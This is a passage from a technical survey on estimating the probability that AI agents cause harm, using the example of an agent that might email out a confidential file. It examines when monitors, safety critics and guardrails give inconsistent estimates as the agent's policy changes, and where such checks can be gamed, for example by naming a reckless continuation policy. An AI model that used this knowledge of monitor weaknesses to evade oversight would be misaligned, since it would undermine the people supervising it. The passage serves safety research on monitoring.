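The toll can be anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the choice of $\pi^+$. Suppose the agent with the confidential file has five steps left and proposes to email the file to an outside address now. If $\pi^+$ never sends the file, the toll is 1. If $\pi^+$ sends it with probability 0.07 at each of the four remaining steps, the toll is 0.75, because the harm might have happened anyway. If $\pi^+$ is certain to send it at the next step, the toll is 0. An operator could therefore lower the toll on harmful actions by naming a reckless continuation policy. Chen's contract fixes the safe default in advance so that operators can't choose the one that gives the lowest toll, and the continuation policy needs to be fixed in advance for the same reason.

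A natural choice is to let $\pi^+$ always take the safe default. If doing nothing is the only default, each toll is the advantage of the agent's action over doing nothing. By the performance-difference identity, the expected tolls add up to the harm probability the agent adds to that baseline, whatever policies it follows. For the agent that sends the file with probability 0.07 at each step, the expected tolls are 0.070, 0.065, 0.061, 0.056 and 0.052, which add up to 0.304. These five values are also the average revisions of a fixed-policy estimate for the baseline. In this use, the drift measures the risk the agent adds and doesn't indicate a fault in the evaluator.

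Chen also proves that the risk measure is *time-consistent*, which is different from being a martingale. If one loss is certain to look no riskier than another at a later step, a time-consistent measure rates it no riskier now. Chen's reference measure is $\rho = \gamma^{-1}\log E[e^{\gamma L}]$, where $L$ is the loss and a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on bad outcomes. With $\gamma = 3$ and the same policy throughout, it gives 0.756 at MILD with five steps left and an average of 0.734 one step later. The mean-revision test would wrongly suggest that the first figure was too high. An analyst should apply the test to $e^{\gamma\rho}$ instead, because its average one step later equals its present value.

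In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a system answers questions with probabilities, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by too much. For a single answer, the guardrail compares releasing it with withholding it and leaves the rule for all other questions unchanged. For the deployment as a whole, the paper compares the guarded system with a baseline policy of constant abstention, which withholds every answer.

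These two comparisons can give very different results. For the agent with the file, blocking only the first of the five steps lowers the harm probability from 0.304 to 0.252, a difference of 0.26 in log-odds. Blocking all five lowers it to 0, a difference of 6.1 when probabilities are clipped at 0.001 to avoid infinite log-odds. Bengio and colleagues note that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect, and they treat the limit for the whole deployment as a separate assumption. They also assume that abstaining is the conservative choice, which may be false for an agent that stops halfway through a database migration.

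The difference between the log-odds of harm under two policies is not a martingale, because log-odds do not average the way probabilities do and the agent follows only one of the policies. A consistency check should test the two probabilities separately.

Fixed-policy estimates are good for audits and contracts because another person given the same policy can recalculate them. But they may describe a future that nobody expects.

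### Averaging over possible policies

An *anticipating estimate* treats the future policy as one more unknown. Let a *plan* be a complete rule for the agent's behaviour until the deadline, including any changes of policy. "The old policy for one step, then the new one" is a plan. If $q_t(\sigma)$ is the evaluator's probability at step $t$ that the agent is following plan $\sigma$, the estimate is

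$$m_t = \sum_\sigma q_t(\sigma)\,h^\sigma(s_t).$$

In the example, the harm estimate is 0.454 if the agent keeps the old policy and 0.340 if it changes policy after one step. The second figure is 0.454 minus the expected fall of 0.114. If both plans are equally likely, the estimate is the average of the two figures, 0.397.

To prove that this is a martingale by the evaluator's own beliefs, write the probability that the evaluator gives to the next state as $P_t(s') = \sum_\sigma q_t(\sigma)P_\sigma(s_t,s')$. The next state includes everything the evaluator will learn in that step, such as an announcement that the developers have installed the new policy. By Bayes' rule, the weight on each plan then becomes

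$$q_{t+1}(\sigma) = \frac{q_t(\sigma)\,P_\sigma(s_t,s')}{P_t(s')}.$$

When one averages the next estimate over $s'$, the factor $P_t(s')$ cancels:

$$E[m_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = \sum_{s'} P_t(s')\sum_\sigma q_{t+1}(\sigma)\,h^\sigma(s') = \sum_\sigma q_t(\sigma)\sum_{s'}P_\sigma(s_t,s')\,h^\sigma(s') = m_t.$$

The last step holds because each $h^\sigma$ is a fixed-policy estimate for its own plan. The policy can change any number of times, since every change is already part of some plan.

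The evaluator has to update its weights. Suppose one of the two policies acts from the start, and the evaluator, not knowing which, gives each a probability of one half. Its estimate at MILD is 0.372. If the run is still at MILD after one step, the probability of the new policy rises to 0.521, so the estimate should be 0.313. If the evaluator kept the weights at one half, it would report 0.316, and its estimates would drift upward by 0.0025 on average over that step.

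A coherent anticipating evaluator can still fail a consistency check badly. Suppose 1,000 runs are at MILD when the developers make a single decision that affects all of them, and they install the new policy. The average revision will be close to −0.057. If the analyst treats the runs as independent, the standard error is 0.008, and the result is seven standard errors from zero. Yet the evaluator may have been right to give even odds on the developers' decision. Every revision reflects that same decision, so adding more runs strengthens the rejection without adding evidence about whether the odds were reasonable. The analyst needs many separate policy decisions to test the odds.

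The proof also holds when the evaluator's beliefs are inaccurate. If an evaluator always gives safety updates a 50% chance of arriving, and they always arrive, it will expect its revisions to average zero but will lower its harm estimate every time. A consistency check on estimates that anticipate policy changes therefore partly tests how well the evaluator predicts what the developers will do.

Predicting the agent can be just as hard. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment, assuming that the agent picks the best option according to its internal model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a second drug then fixes the patient's blood pressure. The paper gives two internal models that both match everything observed before the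 drug. Under one, the expected benefit is 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second. Under the other, it is 0.8 and 0.4. The agent's past behaviour therefore can't show which model it has or which treatment it will choose. In some other cases, the data rule out certain choices. Where they don't, the weights $q_t$ come from the evaluator's prior assumptions.

Anticipating estimates are still the right target for someone who wants to know how likely the harm actually is, for example when deciding whether to start a run that will outlast the current policy.

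### Taking the best or the worst case

The remaining option is to make no forecast of the policy at all. Let

$$h^-_k(s) = \min_\pi h^\pi_k(s), \qquad h^+_k(s) = \max_\pi h^\pi_k(s)$$

be the lowest and highest harm probabilities with $k$ steps left. To reach the minimum, an agent has to take the safest action now and go on doing so:

$$h^-_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h^-_{k-1}(s').$$

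Now let the agent choose its action in any way it likes, with probabilities $\mu(a \mid s)$. The expected next value of the minimum is

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,h^-_{k-1}(s') \;\ge\; h^-_k(s),$$

because an average is never below the smallest of its terms. The same argument with the inequality reversed applies to the maximum. So whatever the agent does, the best-case estimate can only drift up on average and the worst-case estimate can only drift down. Nothing in the argument needs $\mu$ to be the same from one step to the next, so both results survive any change of policy.

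Both are standard facts in control theory. *Martingale approach to control for general jump processes* (2019) explains the first in terms of costs, where the expected total cost rises the longer a controller follows an arbitrary policy before switching to the best one. *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on building infrastructure to power data centres, proves the counterpart for a maximum.

In the example, suppose the agent can follow either the old or the new policy at each step. The best-case estimate then always assumes the new policy, and the worst-case estimate always assumes the old one. When the old policy acts at MILD with five steps left, the best-case estimate rises from 0.290 to an average of 0.339. Over the whole run, the expected rises in the best-case estimate add up to 0.164, which is the probability of harm that the agent could have avoided. When the new policy acts, the worst-case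 estimate falls by 0.039 on average.

This gives two one-sided checks: a best-case estimate is incoherent if it falls on average, and a worst-case estimate is incoherent if it rises on average. The inequalities still hold when revisions are multiplied by nonnegative weights, so an analyst can use the mean revision, or excess movement for estimates up to one half. The slope test gives low estimates negative weights, so the inequalities do not determine the sign of its result.

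The set of policies has to include every way of switching between its members. Suppose one policy sends the file at the first step and never later, and another waits and sends it at the second step. The harm probability is 1 under both, so the minimum is 1. But an agent that starts with the second policy and then changes to the first never sends the file. The minimum falls from 1 to 0 because the evaluator left this combined policy out of the set.

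An agent can also acquire a policy that nobody considered. If a third policy goes straight from MILD to VIOLATED with probability 0.20, a worst-case estimate based on the two known policies rises by 0.042 on average in the first step. The check would detect this rise, but would not show whether the evaluator was incoherent or the agent had adopted a policy outside the assumed set, though either would be useful to know.

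The bounds in these checks are often too wide to be useful, like the range from 0 to 1 for the agent with the file. An evaluator that always reports 1 as its worst case never fails the checks. The bounds narrow only if the evaluator can exclude some policies. For example, if it can exclude every policy that sends the file with probability above 0.07 at any step, the range is 0 to 0.304.

Calculating either bound also requires a model that separates the agent's choices from their results. Dhodapkar and Pishori fit chains to recorded runs, as do Wang and colleagues, and these chains combine the two. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called AgentGuard that keeps them separate by learning a full Markov decision process while the agent runs.

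A best-case estimate measures how much of the danger is unavoidable. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) defines the "danger" of a state this way, as the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any policy. Dhodapkar and Pishori instead use "points of no return" for levels from which the recorded agent has a more than 85% probability of committing a violation within five steps. In research and communication tasks, the probability from ELEVATED is 96.9%, but an agent at that level could still avoid a leak by sending nothing more, so its best-case harm probability could be 0.

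Basing decisions on the best case is risky for the same reason. A developer might let the agent read the file because the agent can still decide not to send it. The developer can use the same argument at the next step, and the best-case estimate stays at 0 until the agent has sent the file. Decision theorists call this problem *time inconsistency*, in which an agent makes a plan and later departs from it although nothing unexpected has happened. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) attributes it to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. A planning horizon that moves forward with the agent can cause this, and a fixed end date removes that cause. The paper's remedy is to work backwards from the end date and value each action by what the agent will actually choose later. For a harm estimate, this means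 assuming the policy that the agent and its overseers will actually follow, even if a safer one is available.

### Harm at the next state

There is one case in which an evaluator can ignore later behaviour entirely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, estimate the probability of harm given the current state $s$, a proposed action $a$, a theory $\tau$ of how the world works, and the data so far. In their main illustration, harm is a property of the next state:

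$$P(H=1 \mid s,a,\tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,P_{\text{harm}}(s').$$

This formula does not depend on the policy, because the action is given and the next state determines whether harm has occurred before the agent can act again. This holds only if the estimate is conditioned on the action. From MILD, the probability of a violation at the next step is 0.13 under the old policy and 0.065 under the new one, but once the evaluator knows that the agent is about to email the file to an outside address, the probability is the same under both.

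The formula works for harms that an observer can recognise in the next state, such as customer records at an outside address. It fails if $P_{\text{harm}}(s')$ has to reflect what the state may lead to. An agent that has just read some credentials has harmed nobody yet, and the chance that it will misuse them depends on its policy. $P_{\text{harm}}(s')$ would then have to be $h^\pi(s')$ for some policy $\pi$, which the evaluator would again have to choose. The general framework of Bengio and colleagues allows such a dependence on policy, since it lets the harm probability be any function of the theory, the context and the data. In their illustration, the theories also describe the policy that produced the data.

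Their experiment estimates harm at the current step. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an "explosion" ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent's policy changes at every step as it learns, but this affects only which data it collects, not what the harm estimate means. One guardrail holds the action fixed and takes the worst case over theories of the world, using the highest harm probability given by any theory that is still plausible. When the guardrail counted many theories as plausible, it blocked almost every action and the agent earned little, but when it counted few, explosions were frequent.

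A guardrail of this kind can stop an agent with tools from sending an email that leaks a file, but it gives no warning during the steps that lead up to the email. A consistency check also can't test its estimates, because successive estimates are about different events, as with a rolling deadline, and a change from one to the next is therefore not a revision. An analyst can instead score each estimate directly against the outcome one step later, provided that the guardrail let the action go ahead.

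## Policy changes during training

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy after every batch of experience, and the harm evaluator often learns from the same experience at the same time. In robotics and simulated control, the evaluator is often a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the probability of future failure from a state and an action. It learns by *bootstrapping*, in which training moves each estimate towards the estimate one step later and uses the real outcome only at the end of a run. Bootstrapping therefore pushes the critic's estimates towards the martingale property, but the policy they apply to keeps changing.

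### One training cycle

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic with the following recursion. Let $I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let a failure end the run. Then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,E_{s' \sim P,\; a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

The value is 1 in a failed state. In any other state, it is the average value one step later, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The average is over both the states the action can lead to and the actions the policy can take next. Training uses this rule to compute a target for a recorded step, then adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to that target.

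Because of the discount, a failure $n$ steps away counts as $\gamma^n$, so the estimate is slightly lower than the probability of failure. Before a failure, the expected next value is the current value divided by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfect critic's estimates rise by about 1% per step on average, which would appear as drift in a consistency check. Multiplying the estimate at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ removes this trend.

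In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, each cycle starts with a set of runs. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The developers store the runs and use them to update the critic and the policy in alternation. The updated policy, which produced none of the critic's data, generates the next runs, so the critic's estimates may already be out of date.

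The threshold also changes between rounds because it equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the previous round's failure rate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a permitted rate of 0.10 and an observed rate of 0.05, an action passes only if its estimate is at most 0.0005.

Since the critic determines which actions the agent may take, retraining it changes the agent's behaviour even if the policy network stays the same. *Value as Memory* (2026) connects the two more directly by giving a robot's policy the value estimate as an input. In both systems, the policy $\pi$ in $h^\pi(s)$ has to include the critic, so every update to the critic is also a policy change.

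### What the guarantees of 2020 assume

Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic and the policy together on an easier task, where failures do little damage, and then fine-tune the policy on a harder one. Their fine-tuning algorithm updates the policy but not the critic. They prove that every policy met during fine-tuning keeps the discounted probability of failure at or below a threshold $\epsilon$, under four assumptions:

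- The critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action it has data on.
- Any step into a failed state has a probability of either zero or more than $\epsilon$.
- The data from the first task cover all states and actions that occur in the second.
- Every safe state offers an action that leads to another safe state.

Under the second assumption, the critic can stay unchanged. Suppose the first policy never leaks the confidential file, and a new kind of action leaks it with probability 0.04. If the first policy takes over afterwards, the action's failure probability is 0.04, so a critic with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. But a fine-tuned policy that takes this action at each of five steps leaks the file with probability $1 - 0.96^5$, or about 0.185. The second assumption excludes such actions. Any action that can fail immediately then scores above the threshold (ignoring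 the discount), whatever the agent does later, so the critic blocks it.

This assumption is unlikely to hold when each of an agent's actions carries a small risk. The paper's experiments do not rely on the assumptions. In them, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, roughly a third as often as one trained without a critic.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues deal with the policy change directly by limiting the KL divergence between successive policies. Before the new policy runs, they have only the old policy's failure rate and the states it visited. The limit keeps those states similar to the ones the new policy will visit.

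As a second safeguard, the critic is trained to overestimate failure, which offsets part of the error in the bound. This deliberate bias makes the critic fail a consistency check even if the policy never changes. If its first estimate is 0.1 too high, its revisions up to the deadline must add up to −0.1 on average.

### What a critic learns from stored runs

Critics usually train on a *replay buffer*, a store of steps from earlier runs. What they end up predicting depends on the training target. Suppose the buffer holds equal numbers of runs from the old and the new policy, all starting at MILD with five steps left, and the agent now follows the new policy. With enough data, the critic's estimates at the start would be:

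| Training target | Whose harm probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the stored run | Mixture of both policies | 0.372 |
| Critic's value for the stored next action | Mixture of both policies | 0.372 |
| Critic's value for a next action drawn from the current policy | New policy | 0.290 |

The first figure is the anticipating estimate of an evaluator that gives each policy a probability of one half. It passes a consistency check on further runs from the same mixture of policies, but on runs of the new policy alone it drifts by −0.022 in the first step. An analyst who tests the critic on held-out runs from the buffer would therefore find nothing wrong, although the critic overstates the risk of the agent now in use.

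Srinivasan and colleagues warn that the critic can overestimate danger if its buffer includes runs from a random early policy. Even a cautious action then looks dangerous, because reckless actions followed it in the data. They therefore train the critic on a small separate buffer of runs from the latest policy, with the critic's own filter applied. If an agent instead becomes more dangerous during training, the older, safer runs in the buffer make the estimate too low.

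Some critics still learn from outcomes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic on stored states, each labelled by whether a walking robot stayed up for a set number of further steps. Failures become rare as the policy improves, so the method keeps safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draws a fixed share of every training batch from each buffer. This prevents the critic from forgetting old failures, but it distorts the estimated probabilities. If 1% of stored states precede a failure and half of each batch is unsafe, a state with a true failure probability of 0.01 gets an estimate of 0.50. Subtracting $\ln 99$ from the log-odds would correct this, but the right correction changes whenever the policy changes the failure rate.

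Their training also includes a "temporal consistency" loss that penalises large falls in the safety score before safe stretches and large rises before failures. This loss has little to do with the martingale property because it depends on how the run turned out.

Drawing the next action from the current policy avoids the mixture. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) explains that this works for any stored step because the recursion takes the first action as given, so the policy affects only what comes next. It does not work for targets that span several steps, because they follow the stored actions. If a critic used three-step targets on the old policy's runs without correction, two of every three steps would still follow the old policy, and the estimate at MILD would be 0.390 instead of 0.290.

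An evaluator that scores only states, as most monitors of language-model agents would, can't use this method. Its target is the estimate at the stored next state, and the policy that generated the data chose the action that led there. The evaluator needs either new runs or importance weights to estimate harm under the current policy.

### How recent critics follow the policy

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) uses stored steps with next actions from the current policy. Its Uncertain Safety Critic mainly addresses a different weakness. The paper shows that a conservative critic of the 2020 kind can rate almost everything as dangerous, which gives the policy no indication of how to become safer. The new method measures how strongly each stored example influences the critic's parameters and treats a high influence as uncertainty. It then raises the estimates mostly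 where the critic is uncertain or the predicted cost is above average. This reduced safety violations by about 40% and the error in the slope of the predicted costs by about 83%.

A policy update often leads the agent into states with little data, so a critic that is more cautious in those states should give some protection when its estimates are out of date. This caution also creates predictable revisions, because the estimate will tend to fall as a run moves from unfamiliar states to familiar ones. The critic predicts a sum of costs rather than a probability, so a consistency check would also have to add the costs already incurred to each estimate.

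Critics can also be too optimistic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports that critics underestimate costs in dangerous regions, the policy then chooses the actions that wrongly look safe, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states. Its method adds a cost near remembered dangerous states and uses a trust region to keep that memory relevant to the current policy. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) also attribute safety violations to estimation bias, and combine a more conservative critic with a limit on exploration that adapts to the cost. A critic can therefore be too pessimistic because of old data and too optimistic because the policy exploits its errors, and these errors may cancel in a mean revision.

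One can also tell the critic which policy it is judging. *$V_0$* (2026) gives its value model a list of recent prompts with the language model's results on them, and the value model predicts the probability of success on a new prompt. When the policy changes, the list changes, so the value model does not need retraining. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) uses this model throughout reinforcement learning without updating it. The approach comes close to estimating $h^\pi(s)$ with $\pi$ as an explicit input, but it makes an estimate only at the start of a response, so there is no sequence of estimates to check. It would also have difficulty with rare harms. If a policy fails once in a thousand tasks, about 90% of lists of 100 tasks contain no failure.

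*SafeAdapt* (2026) restricts the policy instead of updating the critic. It searches for a region of network parameters in which every policy chooses a safe action wherever an unsafe one is available. The harm probability stays at zero within that region, so updates there have no policy part. The method requires labels for unsafe actions and covers only agents that always take their most probable action.

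### The lag from a target network

If a network's estimates serve as its own training targets, each update also changes the targets, which can make training unstable. Developers therefore usually compute the targets with a *target network*, an older copy that they replace at intervals or move slowly towards the main network. Srinivasan and colleagues use a target network, as do Wu and colleagues, who estimate a robot's probability of success. Wu and colleagues move the copy a tenth of the way towards the main network every 16 training steps. Even if the main network stopped changing, the copy would need 112 steps to close half of the gap between them.

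After a policy change, the lag makes revisions predictable. Suppose the critic fits the old policy exactly when the new one arrives, and then trains on the new policy's runs until it matches its targets before each replacement of the copy. The first round of targets combines one step under the new policy with old estimates for the remaining four. Each replacement lets the correction travel back one more step:

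| Training rounds since the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at MILD, five steps left | 0.454 | 0.415 | 0.379 | 0.347 | 0.317 | 0.290 |
| Expected revision at the next step of a run | −0.039 | −0.035 | −0.032 | −0.029 | −0.027 | 0 |

When the policy changed, the true harm probability fell once, by 0.164. The critic's estimate takes five rounds to reflect this, and after the first fall anyone who knows how the critic trains can predict the other four. The estimates are therefore incoherent, even though the policy change is legitimate. After one round, 0.415 is the correct harm probability for an agent that follows the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. At the next step of the run, the estimate is again for one step of the new policy followed by the old one, so it always describes a plan that the agent will not follow.

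In the table, the expected revision within a run equals the change the next training round will make to the estimate, because both compare the present estimate with the average one step later. A check on runs of the current policy can therefore show how much the critic still has to learn. Here, it would show no drift once the critic had caught up with the policy.

*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) measured how predictable the target network is in an agent learning four simple video games. The study compared the main network's parameters with the target network's before and after each replacement. In 97.8% of snapshots, the main network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was. On average, the main network's distance from the next target network was about a third smaller. The paper's method, which trains mainly on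 examples where the two networks agree, raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38%. The size of the effect on harm estimates is unknown because the study measured parameters in agents that learn rewards, but critics that use target networks have the same lag.

### Churn

A single training step can change a policy far more than practitioners expect. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained two agents that learn a value for each action and take the action with the highest value. They used 15 Atari games, with three repetitions each, and after each update checked whether the preferred action had changed in states from the replay buffer. One update changed it in about 9% of states for one agent, whose updates each used 32 recorded steps, and in about 6% for the other. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates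 it takes to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

They then looked for the cause by copying a partly trained agent and continuing its training under altered conditions. Churn stayed high when they fixed the data and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they froze most of the network and trained a linear function on top. Churn therefore comes mainly from how deep networks generalise, and an evaluator built on a deep network can show churn even if the agent's policy is fixed.

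The policy part can still be small. With an average distance of 0.1 between successive policies, the earlier bound allows any change in the harm probability after ten steps. But late in training, when game scores had stopped changing, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update, so most of those changes evidently made little difference to the scores. Harm could be more sensitive than scores if a few of the changed actions are dangerous.

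Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, examined churn, which they define as a change in a network's output for inputs that were not in the training batch. They describe how churn in the critic and churn in the policy reinforce each other. An update changes the critic's values for other inputs, these values push the policy in unintended directions, and the altered policy then gives the critic wrong targets. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, limits policy changes on the states in the current batch, but the policy may change by more than the limit on other states.

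Their remedy penalises changes on a second batch of data. They tested it with six algorithms on 20 simulated tasks and 8 fixed datasets. It reduced churn and usually improved performance. For PPO with networks four times wider than normal, the final score on one walking task rose from 3,014 to 4,917, averaged over six repetitions. On the fixed datasets, performance improved on most tasks and fell on a few.

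Churn in the critic adds a third component to the revision. If the critic reports $h^\pi(s) + e(s)$, where $e$ is its error, then an update that changes the policy to $\pi'$ and the error to $e'$ gives

$$\text{revision} = \text{news part} + \text{policy part} + \big[e'(s') - e(s)\big].$$

An analyst who attributes every change in the harm estimates to the policy, except those explained by new information, will overlook errors in the critic. To separate critic errors from the effects of policy changes, the analyst can save each version of the critic and score the same states with the versions from before and after an update that left the policy unchanged. If the critic filters the agent's actions, this also requires keeping the filter unchanged.

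### Language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents usually collect a batch of runs, divide it into smaller batches and update the model after each. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that the data are off-policy after the first update. With four updates per batch instead of one, training rewards rose further, but performance on test problems improved much less.

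*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports on 74 training runs of language models. Of the 29 with more than one update per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 with a single update. The two groups also differed in their starting models, rewards and length limits, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference.

The lag is often larger for agents that use tools, because their runs take different amounts of time and developers don't want to wait for the slowest. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trains with runs from a policy four updates old. For comparison, it also collected 512 runs under one policy and used them in four updates of 128 runs each, so the model had already been updated one to three times when it trained on the last three groups. This performed worse than collecting a fresh batch for each update. An evaluator fitted to the 512 runs would also become out of date, since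 it describes the policy from before the first update.

Limiting how much the policy changes helps if the limit is effective. Clipping, the usual method, reduces the incentive to move far from the policy that produced the data but does not prevent such moves. In *TROLL* (2025), clipping gave worse results with each doubling of the number of updates per batch, while training with an explicit limit on divergence stayed stable at up to eight times the default number. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) found that even when divergence was limited on a model's responses, the probabilities the model assigned to prompts kept moving away from their starting values throughout training. An evaluator that shares the agent's weights could therefore interpret a prompt differently even when the agent's responses hardly change.

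These experiments show that the policy that generated a language model's recorded runs can be out of date within a single batch. They measured task performance and training stability, and none tracked a harm probability from one update to the next.

### Retraining an evaluator with the policy

Wu and colleagues tested whether retraining a success-probability model as the policy changes helps. A robot arm had to pick up a carrot from a moving conveyor and put it on a plate, or place one shuttlecock on top of another. They trained the model on 50 runs of the initial policy and used its estimates as rewards to improve the policy. Then they collected 50 runs of the improved policy, updated the model and improved the policy again. For comparison, they trained a model once on all 100 runs, keeping the total amount of model and policy training the same as in the first setup.

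| Policy | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Fixed model | 36 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Retrained model, first round | 35 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Retrained model, second round | 42 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

Across both tasks, the retrained model led to 85 successes in 100 attempts and the fixed one to 75, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. Eight of the ten additional successes came from unfamiliar conditions, such as objects in new positions, where the counts were 33 and 25 out of 45. The experiment supports retraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a stale evaluator, because the retrained version also improved its policy in two stages instead of one, which may have contributed to the gain.

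The robot's improvement is also not evidence that the estimates were coherent. Each version of the model learned from the policy before its next improvement, so it was always one round behind the policy. Wu and colleagues also gave failed runs that came close to success a final target above zero. Estimates trained on these targets will tend to be too high, and will fall predictably when those runs end in failure.

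The reported scores for "temporal consistency" measure whether the estimates rise during an expert's demonstration and fall when the recording is played backwards. An estimate that always rose would do well on the first score while violating the martingale property. On the simulated tasks, bootstrapping scored 0.84 for rising in the right order, and training on outcomes scored 0.37. Yet the model trained on outcomes was slightly more accurate at the end of a run, with a mean squared error of 0.04 against 0.06. In theory, both methods estimate the same probability when the policy is fixed.

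## Policy changes during deployment

Developers usually stop training an agent before they deploy it, but its harm estimates can still drift or jump. Developers may change the policy by installing a new model version, rewriting the system prompt or adding a tool. Even a fixed policy may react to earlier events in the run. For example, an agent may give up on an approach after several errors. A high estimate may also trigger an intervention, such as a warning, that changes the agent's behavior.

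Suppose the harm estimates for runs at MILD with five steps left fall by 0.039 on average at the next step. The same drop could occur because the developers installed a safer policy without telling the evaluator, because the evaluator is ignoring part of the history, or because its warnings are reducing harm.

### A fixed policy that reacts to its history

A policy can depend on the whole history, so an agent that becomes careful after reading a privacy notice can be following the same policy throughout. The policy also stays fixed during *in-context learning*, in which a language model adapts to examples and feedback in its context while its weights stay the same. Estimates conditioned on the full record keep the martingale property in both cases, because the proof assumes a fixed policy but allows behaviour to vary between steps.

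The trouble starts when the evaluator keeps only a summary $x$ of the record, such as the risk level, and calculates its estimates $\hat h_k(x)$ from fitted transition probabilities $\hat P(x' \mid x)$. Given the full history, the expected revision is

$$\sum_{x'} \big[P(x' \mid \text{history}) - \hat P(x' \mid x)\big]\,\hat h_{k-1}(x').$$

If something missing from the summary affects the next step, the bracket is not zero and the estimate can drift. After a policy replacement, an estimate that hasn't been updated drifts by the same formula, with the new policy's transition probabilities as the first term. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the size of the drift whether the summary is incomplete or the policy was replaced, and the two problems need different remedies. If the summary is incomplete, the evaluator can go back to its old data and use more of each record. That doesn't solve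 the problem after a replacement, because the old data describe the previous policy.

The current level in SafetyDrift's five-level chain omits some information that helps predict the next level. When Dhodapkar and Pishori added the previous level, they predicted the next one with 81.6% accuracy, up from 75.3%. But a monitor that used both levels did no better than one that used only the current level. Each caught 36 of the 38 violating test runs and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe ones. A chain that is accurate enough for an alarm may still fail a consistency check, because the check can detect errors too small to move the estimate across the alarm's threshold.

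Sometimes the missing information is whether the agent has already made an error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine fixed models on long synthetic tasks. Accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered from a first error. A chain with a constant error rate would understate the risk late in these runs, and its estimates would drift upward as they would if the model had been replaced with a worse one. Most of the models were old by 2026, so the size of the decline may not carry over to current agents.

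Agents also change direction during a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. The researchers scored this confidence by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run looks riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end of a run, but no measure of confidence exceeded 0.60 halfway through.

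The agents often switched from one line of search to another, averaging 8.5 switches per run on one benchmark. The correlation between their confidence and the final result stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 by five steps after it. In coding tasks, where commands leave lasting changes, agents switched less often and their confidence halfway through was more informative about the final result.

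Switching is part of these agents' policies, so a good estimate would stay near the usual success rate until the agent settles on a direction. But the stated confidence averaged 77% halfway through, while only 31% of the runs succeeded. Some of the confidence figures may refer to the current line of search instead of the whole task. If so, they estimate different events, and a consistency check does not apply to them.

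### Pooling different tasks

Omitting the type of task from the state matters especially. Dhodapkar and Pishori found a higher five-step risk at MILD (46.3%) than at CRITICAL (29.5%) because they pooled different types of task. Within each type, they report, higher levels carry higher risks. Most data-handling runs (80 of 100) ended in a violation, as did most communication runs, but only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did.

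Pooling different types of task can make the risk at MILD appear higher than the risk at CRITICAL. As a simplified example, suppose half of the steps at MILD came from communication tasks, with a risk of 85%, and half from technical tasks, with a risk of 5%. The pooled risk would be 45%. Now suppose only a quarter of the steps at CRITICAL came from communication tasks, and the risk for technical tasks was still 5%. Even if every communication run ended in a violation, the pooled risk at CRITICAL would be 29%.

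Pooling also makes estimates drift. Take a smaller chain in which a run at MILD either stays there or goes to VIOLATED. The chance of a violation at each step is 0.32 in communication tasks and 0.01 in technical ones, which gives five-step risks of 0.855 and 0.049. Half of the runs are of each type. An evaluator that records only the level fits one rate to all the steps, 0.119, and calculates its estimates from that:

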